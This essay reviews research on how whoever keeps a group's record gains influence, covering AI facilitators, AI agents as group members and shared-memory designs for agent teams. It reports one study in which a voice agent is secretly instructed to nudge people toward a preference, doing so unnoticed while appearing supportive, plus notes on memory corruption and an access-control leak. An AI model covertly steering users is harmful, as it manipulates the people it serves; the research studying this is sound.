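Other work covers parts of the problem. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) analyses two players with memories of different lengths, but in a game where one's gain is the other's loss. In *Consensus Dynamics in a non-deterministic Naming Game with Shared Memory* (2009), simulated agents can read a common store of words but can't write to it. The store strongly influenced which word they agreed on, so someone outside the group could sway it by filling the store. However, the agents sometimes chose a word that the store hadn't contained at the start.

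The naming game would allow a direct test, and its rules already imply a prediction for the simplest agents. Suppose every agent's memory starts full of its own label and every agent has an assertion strength of zero. The chance that agent i's label wins is then

(Hᵢ + 1) / Σ(Hⱼ + 1),

where the sum covers all the agents. If Ruth remembers 40 labels while Sam and Priya remember six each, her label wins with probability 41/55, or 75%, and each of theirs wins with probability 13%. With equal memories, each would win a third of the time. Ruth takes longer to forget her own label, so she has more chances to repeat it.

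Real models exaggerate majorities, so Sam and Priya might defeat Ruth if they agreed early. An experimenter could test this by running the same model in all three positions and giving the long memory to a different position each time. In another version, Ruth's memory could start with equal numbers of all three labels. If her advantage disappeared, it would have come from her long record of her own view, not from remembering more of what the group had said.

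## Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI

An AI facilitator already has something like the long memory in that proposed test. Software sends it the conversation so far each time it speaks, while people rely on memory and a quick scroll through the chat. The facilitator has no vote, but it can prompt quiet members, restate what people said and, in some designs, argue for an option. In other experiments, AI agents join the group as ordinary members.

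### Facilitators that read everything

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each person had 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. If each good fact counts as plus one and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6 across all 30 facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on every member's own sheet, Myloria came first with 3 points and Eldoron scored only 1 or 2.

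The groups talked in a chat window for ten minutes. Some had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role. GPT-4o received the full transcript every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. It had no facts about the cities. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep score of pros and cons.

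Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than unassisted groups. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the assisted groups, compared with 39% of the unassisted groups. Yet only 23% of the assisted groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unassisted groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

The extra facts hardly changed the balance of the evidence. If each group had added up the facts it mentioned, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups and 60% of the unassisted ones would have chosen Eldoron, the right city. Many groups therefore had enough evidence to choose Eldoron but chose another city. A one-point change in Myloria's score was associated with almost twice as large a shift in the choice between Eldoron and Myloria as a one-point change in Eldoron's. Everyone had started out with Myloria ahead, and that first impression may have affected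 how they interpreted the new facts.

The human facilitators read the same chat and followed the same core instructions as GPT-4o, but their groups mentioned hardly more facts than unassisted groups. The human facilitators sent an average of nine messages of about nine words each, while GPT-4o sent an average of seven, averaging 79 words each. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Since both read the same chat, GPT-4o's advantage in drawing out facts probably came from how it used what it read.

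A second experiment had a better outcome. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten topics, such as teaching and funding. Every member knew the ratings on four topics, plus those on two different topics that only they knew. Candidate A was the best because it had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each.

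Whenever new messages arrived, GPT-5 read the chat and scored three possible actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate against an emerging agreement. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote the corresponding message. In some groups a shared facilitator addressed everybody, and in others each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. Neither kind had access to ratings that members hadn't mentioned.

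Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups voted unanimously for A, the correct decision. With AI facilitators, 26 of 46 groups did so, both when the facilitators were private and when the group shared one. The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high in each AI condition as without facilitation (95% interval 1.15 to 6.28).

### Why one facilitator improved decisions

Chance is unlikely to account for the whole disagreement. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect in the first experiment runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and in the second from 4 to 44 points better. These ranges barely overlap. The experiments also differed in many ways:

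| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own information | All five sheets favoured the same wrong city | Each of the three sheets favoured a different candidate, one of them A |
| How to find the best option | Members weighed the facts themselves | Members learned the counting rule and passed a test on it |
| Reward for a correct decision | None | $1.50 each |
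| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds, and on request | When the model judged that one would help |
| What counted as correct | Most members reported the best city | All three members voted for A |
| Correct without facilitation | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with AI facilitation | 23% | 57% |

The hiring task may have been easier for a facilitator to help with. One member of each hiring group began with a reason to support the right candidate, so the facilitator only had to keep the group from dropping that view. In the city task, no member began with a reason to support the right answer. The hiring task wasn't easier in general, because unassisted groups did about as well on both tasks and the hiring groups had to be unanimous.

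The form of the summaries probably mattered too. GPT-5's instructions included a sample summary that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. Members knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings won, so they could identify the winner from such a summary once enough ratings had been shared. GPT-4o's scoreboard listed pros and cons, so members still had to decide, for example, whether friendly residents outweighed humid weather.

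GPT-5 could also identify what was missing from the discussion because its prompt listed the topics. The shared facilitator's prompt named the member who held each private topic. This let the facilitator ask the right person about funding, though its instructions forbade it to reveal which topics were private. GPT-4o was told only that people might have different information.

Nobody has run both facilitators on the same task, so it is unknown how much each difference between them contributed. The transcripts offer some clues. Unassisted hiring groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for A. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, and those with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not reliably more than the unassisted groups. Private facilitation produced just as many correct decisions without clearly bringing out more of this evidence.

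Córdova and colleagues also worked out whether A was ahead on the evidence each member had from their own sheet and everything the group had said. A was ahead for all three members in 15 of the unassisted groups, 12 of those with private facilitators and 19 of those with a shared one. Six of the 11 facilitated groups in which A was ahead for nobody still voted unanimously for A, compared with one of eight such unassisted groups. These numbers are small, but something other than a correct count of the evidence must have produced those votes. Facilitated groups of both kinds were much more likely than unassisted groups to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Since only unanimous votes for A counted as correct, part of the gain may have come from greater agreement.

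### Did the facilitators favour an option?

Neither experiment measured whether the facilitator steered its group towards a particular option. Alsobay and colleagues found that AI-facilitated groups spread their facts somewhat more evenly across the three cities, which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't promoting any one city. The researchers published every message GPT-4o sent, so others could check whether its scoreboards left out facts or favoured a city.

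The hiring facilitator had more opportunity to influence the group's choice. When it played devil's advocate, its instructions were to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give "strong reasons" for choosing that rival. If the group had already settled on A, the right candidate, the facilitator had to argue for a wrong one. Devil's-advocate messages reached 56% of the people with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one. Participants chose a candidate both before and after the discussion, so comparing their votes could show whether they moved towards the rival that GPT-5 named. Having software pick the rival at random would make this a better test, because GPT-5 may have picked the one that members were already starting to favour.

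*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups dividing money between charities. It reports that one of its AI facilitators lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, which changed the real payout. Facilitation did not reliably bring members closer to agreement, yet participants preferred it to talking without a facilitator. This shows that people can be content with a facilitator that shifts their decision. The shift can't be judged for accuracy, because there is no correct way to divide money between charities.

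In the city and hiring experiments, the AI's role let it read the whole discussion. Córdova and colleagues did not vary what the facilitator could read, only who could read its messages, much as Gao and colleagues varied who could read a transcript. The members could read the group chat too, but the AI had the advantage of being able to reread all of it in seconds. Limiting some facilitators to the last five messages, while keeping their instructions the same, would show how much that advantage matters.

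### AI agents as members

An AI member can gain influence by being useful. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), AI agents joined four-person forecasting teams and contributed 18% of the conversation. In one set of forecasts, the teams' accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.4%, a gain of borderline statistical significance. The agents helped most when both they and the people were already fairly good at forecasting.

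*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a game with no right answer, so accuracy can't justify anyone's influence in it. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape, a tangram. In each round, software paired the members at random, and each wrote one sentence without seeing the partner's. They then saw both sentences and a score for how similar they were in meaning. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

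The table shows how similar the members' descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also shows whether the people or the agents moved further towards the other side's original way of describing the shape.

| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity at the end | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but possibly by chance |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
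| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree on a human description. The group with three agents, for example, used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, people and agents pushed for different descriptions. With 18, the group settled on the agents' style and used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group agreed less with its final description than people in groups with fewer agents did.

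Chen and colleagues attribute this pull to two features of the agents. The agents all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were already similar, and they changed less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people moved towards their partners' wording more than agents did. Both became more settled in the last 20 rounds, but people's habits still changed more. When enough agents keep using similar wording and people keep adjusting theirs, the group ends up with wording close to the agents'.

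The researchers then varied the agents' instructions in groups of eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents either to reuse and imitate a partner's phrasing (high adoption) or to keep their own wording as stable as possible and make only small adjustments (high persistence). High adoption did not reliably change how much the group agreed, while high persistence reduced agreement by about 10%.

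The researchers measured influence by identifying who first spread the words and ideas that lasted to the end. They scored the agents' contribution to each from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers, and then divided the score for ideas by the score for words. With ordinary instructions, the agents scored 0.61 for words and the ratio was 0.60, which puts their score for ideas at about 0.36. They had supplied more than their share of the lasting words but less than their share of the lasting ideas. The ratio fell to 0.34 with high adoption and rose to 1.30 with high persistence.

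The Friedkin-Johnsen model similarly predicts that a strongly anchored member gains influence while the group's opinions end up further apart. A member who never forgets their own earlier statements might behave like the persistent agents.

But the agents were persistent because they were instructed to be, and the researchers did not vary how much the agents remembered. A good memory could just as easily support high adoption, since an agent must remember a partner's phrasing to imitate it. People could see up to five recent rounds on their screens. Members met one partner at a time, so no agent had the facilitator's view of the whole group, and the experiment tests the stability of a member's statements but not access to a record. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when agents supply more of the ideas and when they supply fewer of the words.

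A more basic weakness is that each version of the experiment had only one group. The 24 members influence one another for 40 rounds, so an early accident, such as a memorable comparison with a rabbit, can shape all of their final descriptions. Repeating each version with several groups might change the pattern considerably. Another result does fit the stability explanation. When the researchers replaced the eight agents' model with a smaller one that was less consistent from round to round, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and people agreed more among themselves.

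In a questionnaire after the experiment, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. They were more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. An agent could therefore gain influence by making its wording common in the group, even among people who would have resisted the same wording from a single AI partner.

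### At the table or in a separate room

People can resist an agent's influence only if they notice it, and whether they notice may depend on where they meet the agent. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners hold video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent based on GPT-4o. One question was which facilities a school on Mars should put first. One person in each pair started out preferring gyms and mental health spaces, and the other preferred science labs. Neither knew that Lisa had instructions to nudge them towards cultural and creative spaces.

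Each pair tried three arrangements, with a different question each time. In the first, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak during pauses. In the second, it waited at the edge of the screen, where it could hear the discussion and raise a hand, until somebody invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the main discussion, and each person could visit it in a private room.

People challenged Lisa more when they met it in pairs. One person's doubts encouraged the other's, and some people spoke up for their partner when Lisa sided against that partner. But politeness gave Lisa more chances to push its view, because people treated it like a colleague, invited it to speak when the conversation flagged, and didn't want their partner to see them being rude. Most pairs that invited Lisa in from the edge never sent it back.

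In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa. They came with specific questions, and Lisa typically praised their ideas and worked its assigned preference into the reply. One participant, planning a course on global citizenship, asked about using cooking to bring students together. Lisa agreed warmly, then suggested tracing a spice's journey across the world. Another pair had settled on cultural experiences for the same course, went to their separate rooms, and came back focused on trade. Johnson and colleagues conclude that Lisa's influence went unnoticed in the private rooms because people took it for support.

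The private rooms also let people report only the parts of Lisa's comments that helped their case, since nobody else knew what it had said there. Some presented Lisa as being on their side when it may not have been. The person returning from the room was the record holder and could choose what to share, as Ruth can with her notes.

This experiment did vary how much of the discussion the AI could follow. At the table and at the edge, Lisa could follow everything, though its software kept only the last ten turns word for word and summarized the rest. In a private room, it could hear neither the main discussion nor the other room. But Lisa's visibility and people's control over it also changed between the arrangements, so the separate effect of what it could follow is unclear. Every pair worked with Lisa, and participants' ratings of its influence did not differ reliably between the arrangements,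 so the size of its influence is unknown. The spice and trade examples still suggest that an agent can redirect a discussion it hasn't heard.

### Speaking for a minority

An AI that takes private messages can receive dissent that most of the group has never heard. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether such an AI could help a junior member disagree with three seniors. Their 24 groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. In their instructions, the researchers encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors could award the junior a bonus, which made it risky for the junior to disagree with them.

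Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument of its own after every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this, so the seniors couldn't tell which of the AI's posts came from the junior.

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe disagreeing. On average, they rated how safe they felt at 3.2 out of 7 with the relay, compared with 4.3 without AI and 4.1 when the AI posted only its own counterarguments. They also felt they had less influence. They typed somewhat more with the relay, although this could be due to chance.

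Interviews suggest a reason. Some seniors said they had ignored the AI's posts because they came from an AI, and juniors had to watch their own arguments, posted by the AI, fail. A junior who defended one of these arguments might have revealed its source. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion could have moved on by then. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the outcome, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out.

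Final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. That figure combines all the conditions, so it doesn't show whether either kind of AI support changed any decisions. There was also no correct choice against which to judge whether the seniors had too much influence.

Both versions of the AI read the group chat. Only the relay also read the junior's private messages, but it spoke for the junior too, so the effects of the extra access and the speaking role can't be separated. The seniors could still dismiss the relay, even though it had seen more of the group's disagreement than any of them had. Posting the same argument under the junior's name in some groups and the AI's in others would show how much of that dismissal was due to the name.

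## Designs for shared records and how they have been tested

A group worried about its note-taker's influence could change who reads the notes, who writes them, what goes into them, or who makes the decision. Engineers have built and tested several such designs, mostly for teams of AI agents. Their tests usually measure how often the group is right, whether private information leaks, or whether a reader can trace an entry to its writer. None of the tests described here measured whether a design reduced a record holder's influence. Many benchmarks of AI memory couldn't measure this because, as *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out, they involve a single user and don't identify which stored entry affected an answer.

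### Letting everyone read the record

Letting everyone read the notes removes one obvious advantage of being the note-taker. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested the effect of access on pairs of agents that each needed a value from the other. Under one version of the instructions, 49 of 50 pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded when both agents could read the same memory store. When the researchers made the stores private, all 50 pairs failed, and the agents kept searching their own stores for an entry that could not arrive.

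Giving people or agents access to a shared record doesn't ensure that they read it. Every agent checked the shared store at the start, when it was still empty, so each had to check again to find its partner's entry. Claude Sonnet 5 agents had the same shared store but succeeded in at most one of 50 attempts. Similarly, Ruth's colleagues could have access to all eleven pages of her notes but open only the summary.

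Equal access also exposes everyone to the same mistakes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of six agents that read invented sources and posted claims to a shared memory. A separate agent then answered a question using only that memory. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, this agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 did barely better than three much smaller models.

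When a true claim stood beside the false one, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time and named both answers 29% of the time. With three or more false claims beside a true one, the share of purely false answers rose to 42%. This was a severe test, because the reader had no other source of information. Ruth's colleagues would have their own memories, and a colleague who remembers things differently can protect the group as the competing claim did.

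This is a reason to keep some records private even in a group that shares most things. In *CoMem* (2026), agents keep their own experiences and add a lesson to the common pool only after it has held up across several tasks. The aim is to stop the agents from becoming too alike.

Shared records can also reduce privacy. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a memory service for organisations that run many agents, and ArgusFleet, a program that tests it. Each MemClaw entry has a scope of one agent, a team called a fleet, or the whole organisation. When an agent searches, the service is meant to find entries similar in meaning to the query, remove those the agent may not see, set aside outdated ones, attach details of who wrote the rest, and rank them.

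To test scope, ArgusFleet set up four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself, and all 24 agents tried to find all eight. Searches returned the secret in 44% of the attempts that should have failed, and missed it in 14% of those that should have succeeded. Agents could also fetch an entry directly if they knew its identifier. An agent without clearance to read other fleets' entries fetched one this way, because the service checked the agent's identity but not its clearance. The operators fixed this fault the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed.

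A separate test measured how new entries spread. Agents found 117 of 120 new entries from their own fleet, typically within a second, and none of 80 from other fleets. The test of scope, by contrast, had found many leaks through search. On a hiring panel, scopes could let every panellist read a referee's confidential remark while keeping it from other staff, but they would also give whoever sets them a new way to withhold information.

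### Keeping the original words

A summary shared with everyone still reflects its writer's choices about what to include, so a group might share the full transcript instead. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for this in *GroupMemBench*. They used GPT-5 to generate long workplace conversations with side discussions, disagreements and reversed decisions, and asked questions about them. Some answers depended on who was asking. For example, "token" might mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another.

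The researchers compared a plain keyword search of the original messages with five memory systems that use AI models to process messages as they arrive. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-5 answered correctly with each method.

| Method | All questions | Decisions that had changed | Words with several meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 43 | 25 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 26 | 5 | 11 |
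| MemGPT | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| A-Mem | 35 | 22 | 26 |
| HippoRAG | 40 | 27 | 30 |
| Hindsight | 46 | 18 | 38 |

Keyword search beat four of the five memory systems, although it did no processing beyond building an index. The main problem was finding the right message. Depending on the method tested, retrieval missed it for 41% to 79% of questions, while GPT-5 had the message but still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%.

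Yang and colleagues blame the problem on designs made for a single user. A system can reasonably replace a person's older statement with a newer one that contradicts it, but if Sam and Priya contradict each other, the record should keep both statements with the right names. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) addresses this by training a model to write separate notes for each speaker.

The scores are low partly by design, because the researchers accepted a question only after a basic search system had failed to answer it. If anything, that filter should have lowered keyword search's score, which makes its good result more striking. The benchmark measures accuracy but doesn't compare the same record with and without speakers' names, so it can't show how much of the error came from losing them. A transcript is also long and may make people less candid, as described earlier.

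### Controlling who writes and changes it

A complete record is less useful if someone can quietly edit it. MemClaw records who wrote each entry and can link the entry to earlier ones. ArgusFleet created 50 chains of four entries, in which agents observed a fault, guessed its cause, fixed it and checked the repair. Every chain could be traced back to its start, with the correct writer at each step. This test measures traceability, which Ruth's colleagues could use to see that she wrote a line, but not to judge whether the line was fair.

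MemClaw also handles entries that contradict each other. When two agents gave different values for the same fact, such as the region where a service runs, the newer entry replaced the older in all 90 cases where the system accepted both. But the system rejected 206 of the 400 entries in this test, mostly as duplicates. A filter for repeated text can discard a correction before the system detects the conflict, because "The service runs in Dublin" and "The service runs in London" are almost the same sentence. The test's repetitive wording caused some of these rejections.

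The rule that the newest entry takes precedence makes sense for a server's location, but it could be harmful in a deliberation. If Sam records that a referee had doubts and Ruth later records that the referee was satisfied, marking Sam's entry as outdated would settle their disagreement in Ruth's favour just because she wrote last. Margalit and colleagues tested only their own service, and they didn't measure the quality of decisions or any agent's influence.

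Ding and colleagues warn that someone who deliberately corrupts a shared memory may affect what agents do long after that person's session has ended. They also found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting it or undoing its effects.

Committees have long had a way to correct their records. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American associations use, the secretary drafts the minutes and the chair asks for corrections at the next meeting. Once the members have settled any corrections, the minutes become the official record. A member who dislikes the draft has to propose a specific correction, and members who missed the original meeting may take part in correcting it. If someone finds an error after approval, the group can amend the minutes, but only by a formal decision, so the secretary can't change them alone.

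The same manual advises secretaries to record what the group did and leave out what members said. This gives a secretary less room to slant the account of the discussion, but it also means that approved minutes may contain none of the evidence. A hiring panel that wanted to keep its evidence would have to approve a fuller summary, and the Finnish return-to-work meetings suggest that approval is a weak check on such summaries. The study of those meetings observed corrections but didn't measure influence.

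Rotating note-takers would stop one person from shaping every record, but it wouldn't make any single set of notes fairer, and chance would decide who took notes at the most important meeting. Having two people take notes separately would be a better check, though not a perfect one, since Bundy and McCone recorded the same five decisions when Kennedy had clearly approved only one.

If a group drew lots for note-taker, rotation could also help researchers test whether the job gives a member more influence. They could ask members for their preferences before each meeting, then compare how close the group's decisions came to the note-taker's preference and to everyone else's. Because chance picked the note-taker, a consistent difference would show the effect of having the job.

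### Controlling what goes in

Fixing the selection rule before the discussion stops a note-taker from choosing whichever rule helps a favourite candidate. It doesn't ensure a good record, because whether a rule worked in the CrossProfile experiments depended on who held the misleading facts. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* therefore recommends that designers aim for the right balance of evidence between the options.

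Balance is harder to define. Giving each option the same number of favourable and unfavourable facts would hide a real difference between a strong candidate and a weak one. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that stores arguments for and against a proposition and, when there isn't room to retrieve them all, keeps the two sides in the same ratio as in memory. With six arguments for, three against and room for three, it would retrieve the two strongest for and the strongest against. This method can't correct for arguments that never entered the memory.

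Another design links each line of a summary to the passage that supports it. These links let a reader catch misquotations but not omissions, because a fact the writer left out has no line to link from. Readers could find omissions by listing the transcript passages that no line cites. The reconstruction test that Cunningham and colleagues used on parliamentary debates could also show which speakers a summary had neglected, although they didn't measure anyone's influence.

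A selection rule cannot keep a fact that nobody stated. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by controlling the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The software uses these reports and the transcript to calculate a score, where lower is better. The score rises with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature agreement, and falls when someone contributes new evidence.

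A controller then chooses among four moves. It can challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, request a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average, and the other two moves go to the agent that has spoken least. The software first tries the possible moves on copies of the discussion. If the controller's choice scores worse than the best alternative by more than a set limit, the software replaces it. The limit comes from practice discussions, and Babu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the controller's choice will stay within it at a chosen rate. The proof concerns the score, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

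The table shows average accuracy across 12 models on HiddenBench and across a partly different set of 12 models on travel-planning tasks that the researchers generated.

| | HiddenBench | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speak in a fixed order | 26% | 50% |
| Every agent has all the facts, with no discussion | 70% | 37% |
| Simple rules choose the next move | 83% | 65% |

The gain on HiddenBench is very large, but the benchmark suits this method. Its private facts always favour the right answer, so asking a quiet agent for something new is nearly always a good idea. Where private facts favour a wrong option, as in half of the CrossProfile tasks, the same request might bring out misleading evidence. The improvement on the travel tasks was much smaller.

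Much of the benefit may also come from asking for evidence at all, since agents in the standard HiddenBench discussion just respond to earlier messages. Accuracy stayed high when the software picked at random among the moves within the limit. Removing the move that brings in quiet agents lowered accuracy the most.

Consilience reduces the risk that a chair will ask overly narrow questions, but it gives its controller some of a chair's power. In one version, the controller is a language model that reads the transcript and every agent's estimates before choosing the next move. It can't add evidence or vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. The researchers measured accuracy but didn't check whether the controller favoured particular agents or answers.

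### Counting sources instead of names

Removing the names beside each fact could help or hurt in the CrossProfile experiments. In a real group, it would also remove evidence of genuine agreement along with repetition. A record could instead show how many independent sources support a claim, regardless of how many members stated it.

Li and colleagues tested several rules of this kind for admitting claims to their agents' shared memory. One rule required two independent sources and treated similarly worded sources as copies. Another accepted a claim only if it was recent, came from an official source and nothing contradicted it. Under a third, a language model judged each claim. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

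| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Official source, no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |
| Language model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% |

Requiring two sources blocked true claims even more than false ones, because many true claims had only one source. The rule rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but when a copy was reworded, the final reader repeated the claim about two-thirds of the time. The official-source rule rejected both kinds of copy, but when the researchers labelled a reworded copy as an official document, the reader repeated the false claim in 70% of tests.

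The researchers also tested a rule that used perfect information about which sources were copies. It blocked all the copied claims but admitted 95% of false claims that had separate support and 90% of true ones. Two people can make the same mistake independently, so knowing that sources are independent doesn't show that they are right.

Much of what the agents posted was repetition. When the researchers stopped Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Reading the memory had therefore added much apparent agreement without adding many new errors.

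These tests measured how often false claims entered the memory and how often a reader believed them. They did not measure the influence of the agents that posted the claims. Ruth's panel could apply the idea by writing down where each colleague learned a fact. If four people mention a candidate's experience and all cite the same application form, the chair can see that they share one source.

### Separating the writer from the decision maker

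A group can also have one member write the record and another make the decision. The writer then can't directly decide the outcome, but may still have nearly as much influence over it. CrossProfile separated the two roles, and in its classic version the choice of record still changed Qwen's accuracy by 71 percentage points. Separation helps more if the decision maker attended the discussion or can read the transcript.

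Belief Engine offers a different kind of protection, by making the reasons for an agent's change of stance open to audit. Software outside the language model keeps the agent's stance on one proposition, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into arguments for and against, and the software gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. If two arguments on the same side are very similar, only the stronger counts, which prevents simple repetition from moving the agent. The software then calculates

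L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ) and S = 2 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ) − 1.

Here S is the stance, sᵢ is the strength of argument i, and pᵢ is 1 if the argument is in favour and −1 if it is against. The setting γᵢ equals the agent's anchoring for arguments it started with and its "uptake" for arguments it encountered later. The agent receives S and writes its next message to match that stance.

Suppose an agent with anchoring of 0.5 starts with two arguments for hiring a candidate, each with strength 0.8. Its stance is 0.32. Sam then reports that the candidate missed important deadlines, an argument against hiring with strength 0.9. The agent's stance falls to 0.18 with uptake of 0.4, or to 0.02 with uptake of 1. An auditor can see which argument caused the change and how much weight it received.

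The settings worked as intended in simulated debates. GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour of compulsory voting and was given arguments against it for 15 rounds. Its final stance score was 0.81 with uptake set to 0.2, and −0.49 with uptake set to 1. A separate model also estimated the agents' stances from their messages, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned stances.

The method was much less successful at explaining people. Yang and colleagues applied it to 2,495 participants in online discussions whose opinions had been recorded before and after. Its typical error in reconstructing their final opinions was 0.47, against 0.49 for assuming nobody changed their mind. It did far better for people who moved toward the evidence (0.40 against 0.72), but the researchers could identify those people only from their final opinions.

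Of these designs, Belief Engine comes closest to measuring influence. In the example, an auditor could delete Sam's argument and recalculate the stance. It would return to 0.32, which means Sam's argument had moved it by 0.14 towards opposition. The tests used debates between two agents, or people's discussions treated as two-agent debates. The software labels later arguments only as the agent's own or its opponent's, so a version for groups would need to store each speaker's name. Recalculation would also miss any effect Sam had on what other members said next.

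The audit applies only to the stance that the software calculates and imposes on the agent, not to how an ordinary language model or a person reaches a decision. It also covers only the arguments that reached the agent, so the audit trail would be clear even if the decision maker had read a slanted summary.

### A biased summary

Suppose Ruth's panel has three candidates left, and each strength counts as plus one and each weakness as minus one. The panel has mentioned these facts:

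| Candidate | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Closed the monthly accounts faster; came top in the accounting test; a referee praised his accuracy | Has never managed a team |
| Beth | Managed twelve people; can start at once | Missed two filing deadlines |
| Carl | Knows the company's software | Wants to work part-time |

Amir scores 2, Beth 1 and Carl 0. Ruth prefers Beth, and her summary leaves out the praise for Amir, which only Priya mentioned, and Beth's missed deadlines, which only Sam mentioned. Everything in the summary is true, but going by the summary alone, Beth scores 2 and Amir 1. Priya also knows that Beth's last employer wouldn't hire her again, but she hasn't told anyone.

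| Design | Would it reveal what Ruth left out? | Would it bring out what Priya knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the summary | Only if Sam or Priya notices | No |
| Everyone reads the full transcript | Yes, if someone compares it with the summary | No |
| The system logs writers and changes | No, because Ruth never entered the facts | No |
| Members correct and approve the summary | Possibly, if Sam and Priya remember their remarks | Possibly, if the draft reminds her |
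| Note-takers rotate | No, unless two people take notes at once | No |
| A fixed rule keeps the facts that fewest members stated | It would have kept both facts | No |
| The summary must list strengths and weaknesses for each candidate | Only in part, because Beth's weaknesses are blank | Possibly, if someone asks about the blank |
| Each line links to its source | No | No |
| Software lists passages that no line cites | Yes | No |
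| The record hides how many members stated a fact | No | No |
| A separate decision maker reads only the summary | No | No |
| Belief Engine logs what moved the decision maker | No | No |
| A controller asks quiet members for new facts | Possibly, if Sam or Priya repeats a remark | Probably |

Correcting only some of a summary's omissions can still leave the wrong result. If the chair notices that no weaknesses are listed for Beth and Sam mentions the deadlines, Beth's score falls to 1, level with Amir's. The praise for Amir is still missing, and the summary gives no sign of the gap because it already lists two strengths for him. The group could recover the praise only from the transcript, Priya's memory or the referee's letter.

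The design that would probably draw out Priya's knowledge doesn't ensure that it reaches the decision maker. If Priya told the panel about Beth's employer, Ruth could leave that out too when she updated the summary. The panel would need to ask for missing facts during the discussion, and someone other than Ruth would need to check the summary against the transcript afterwards.
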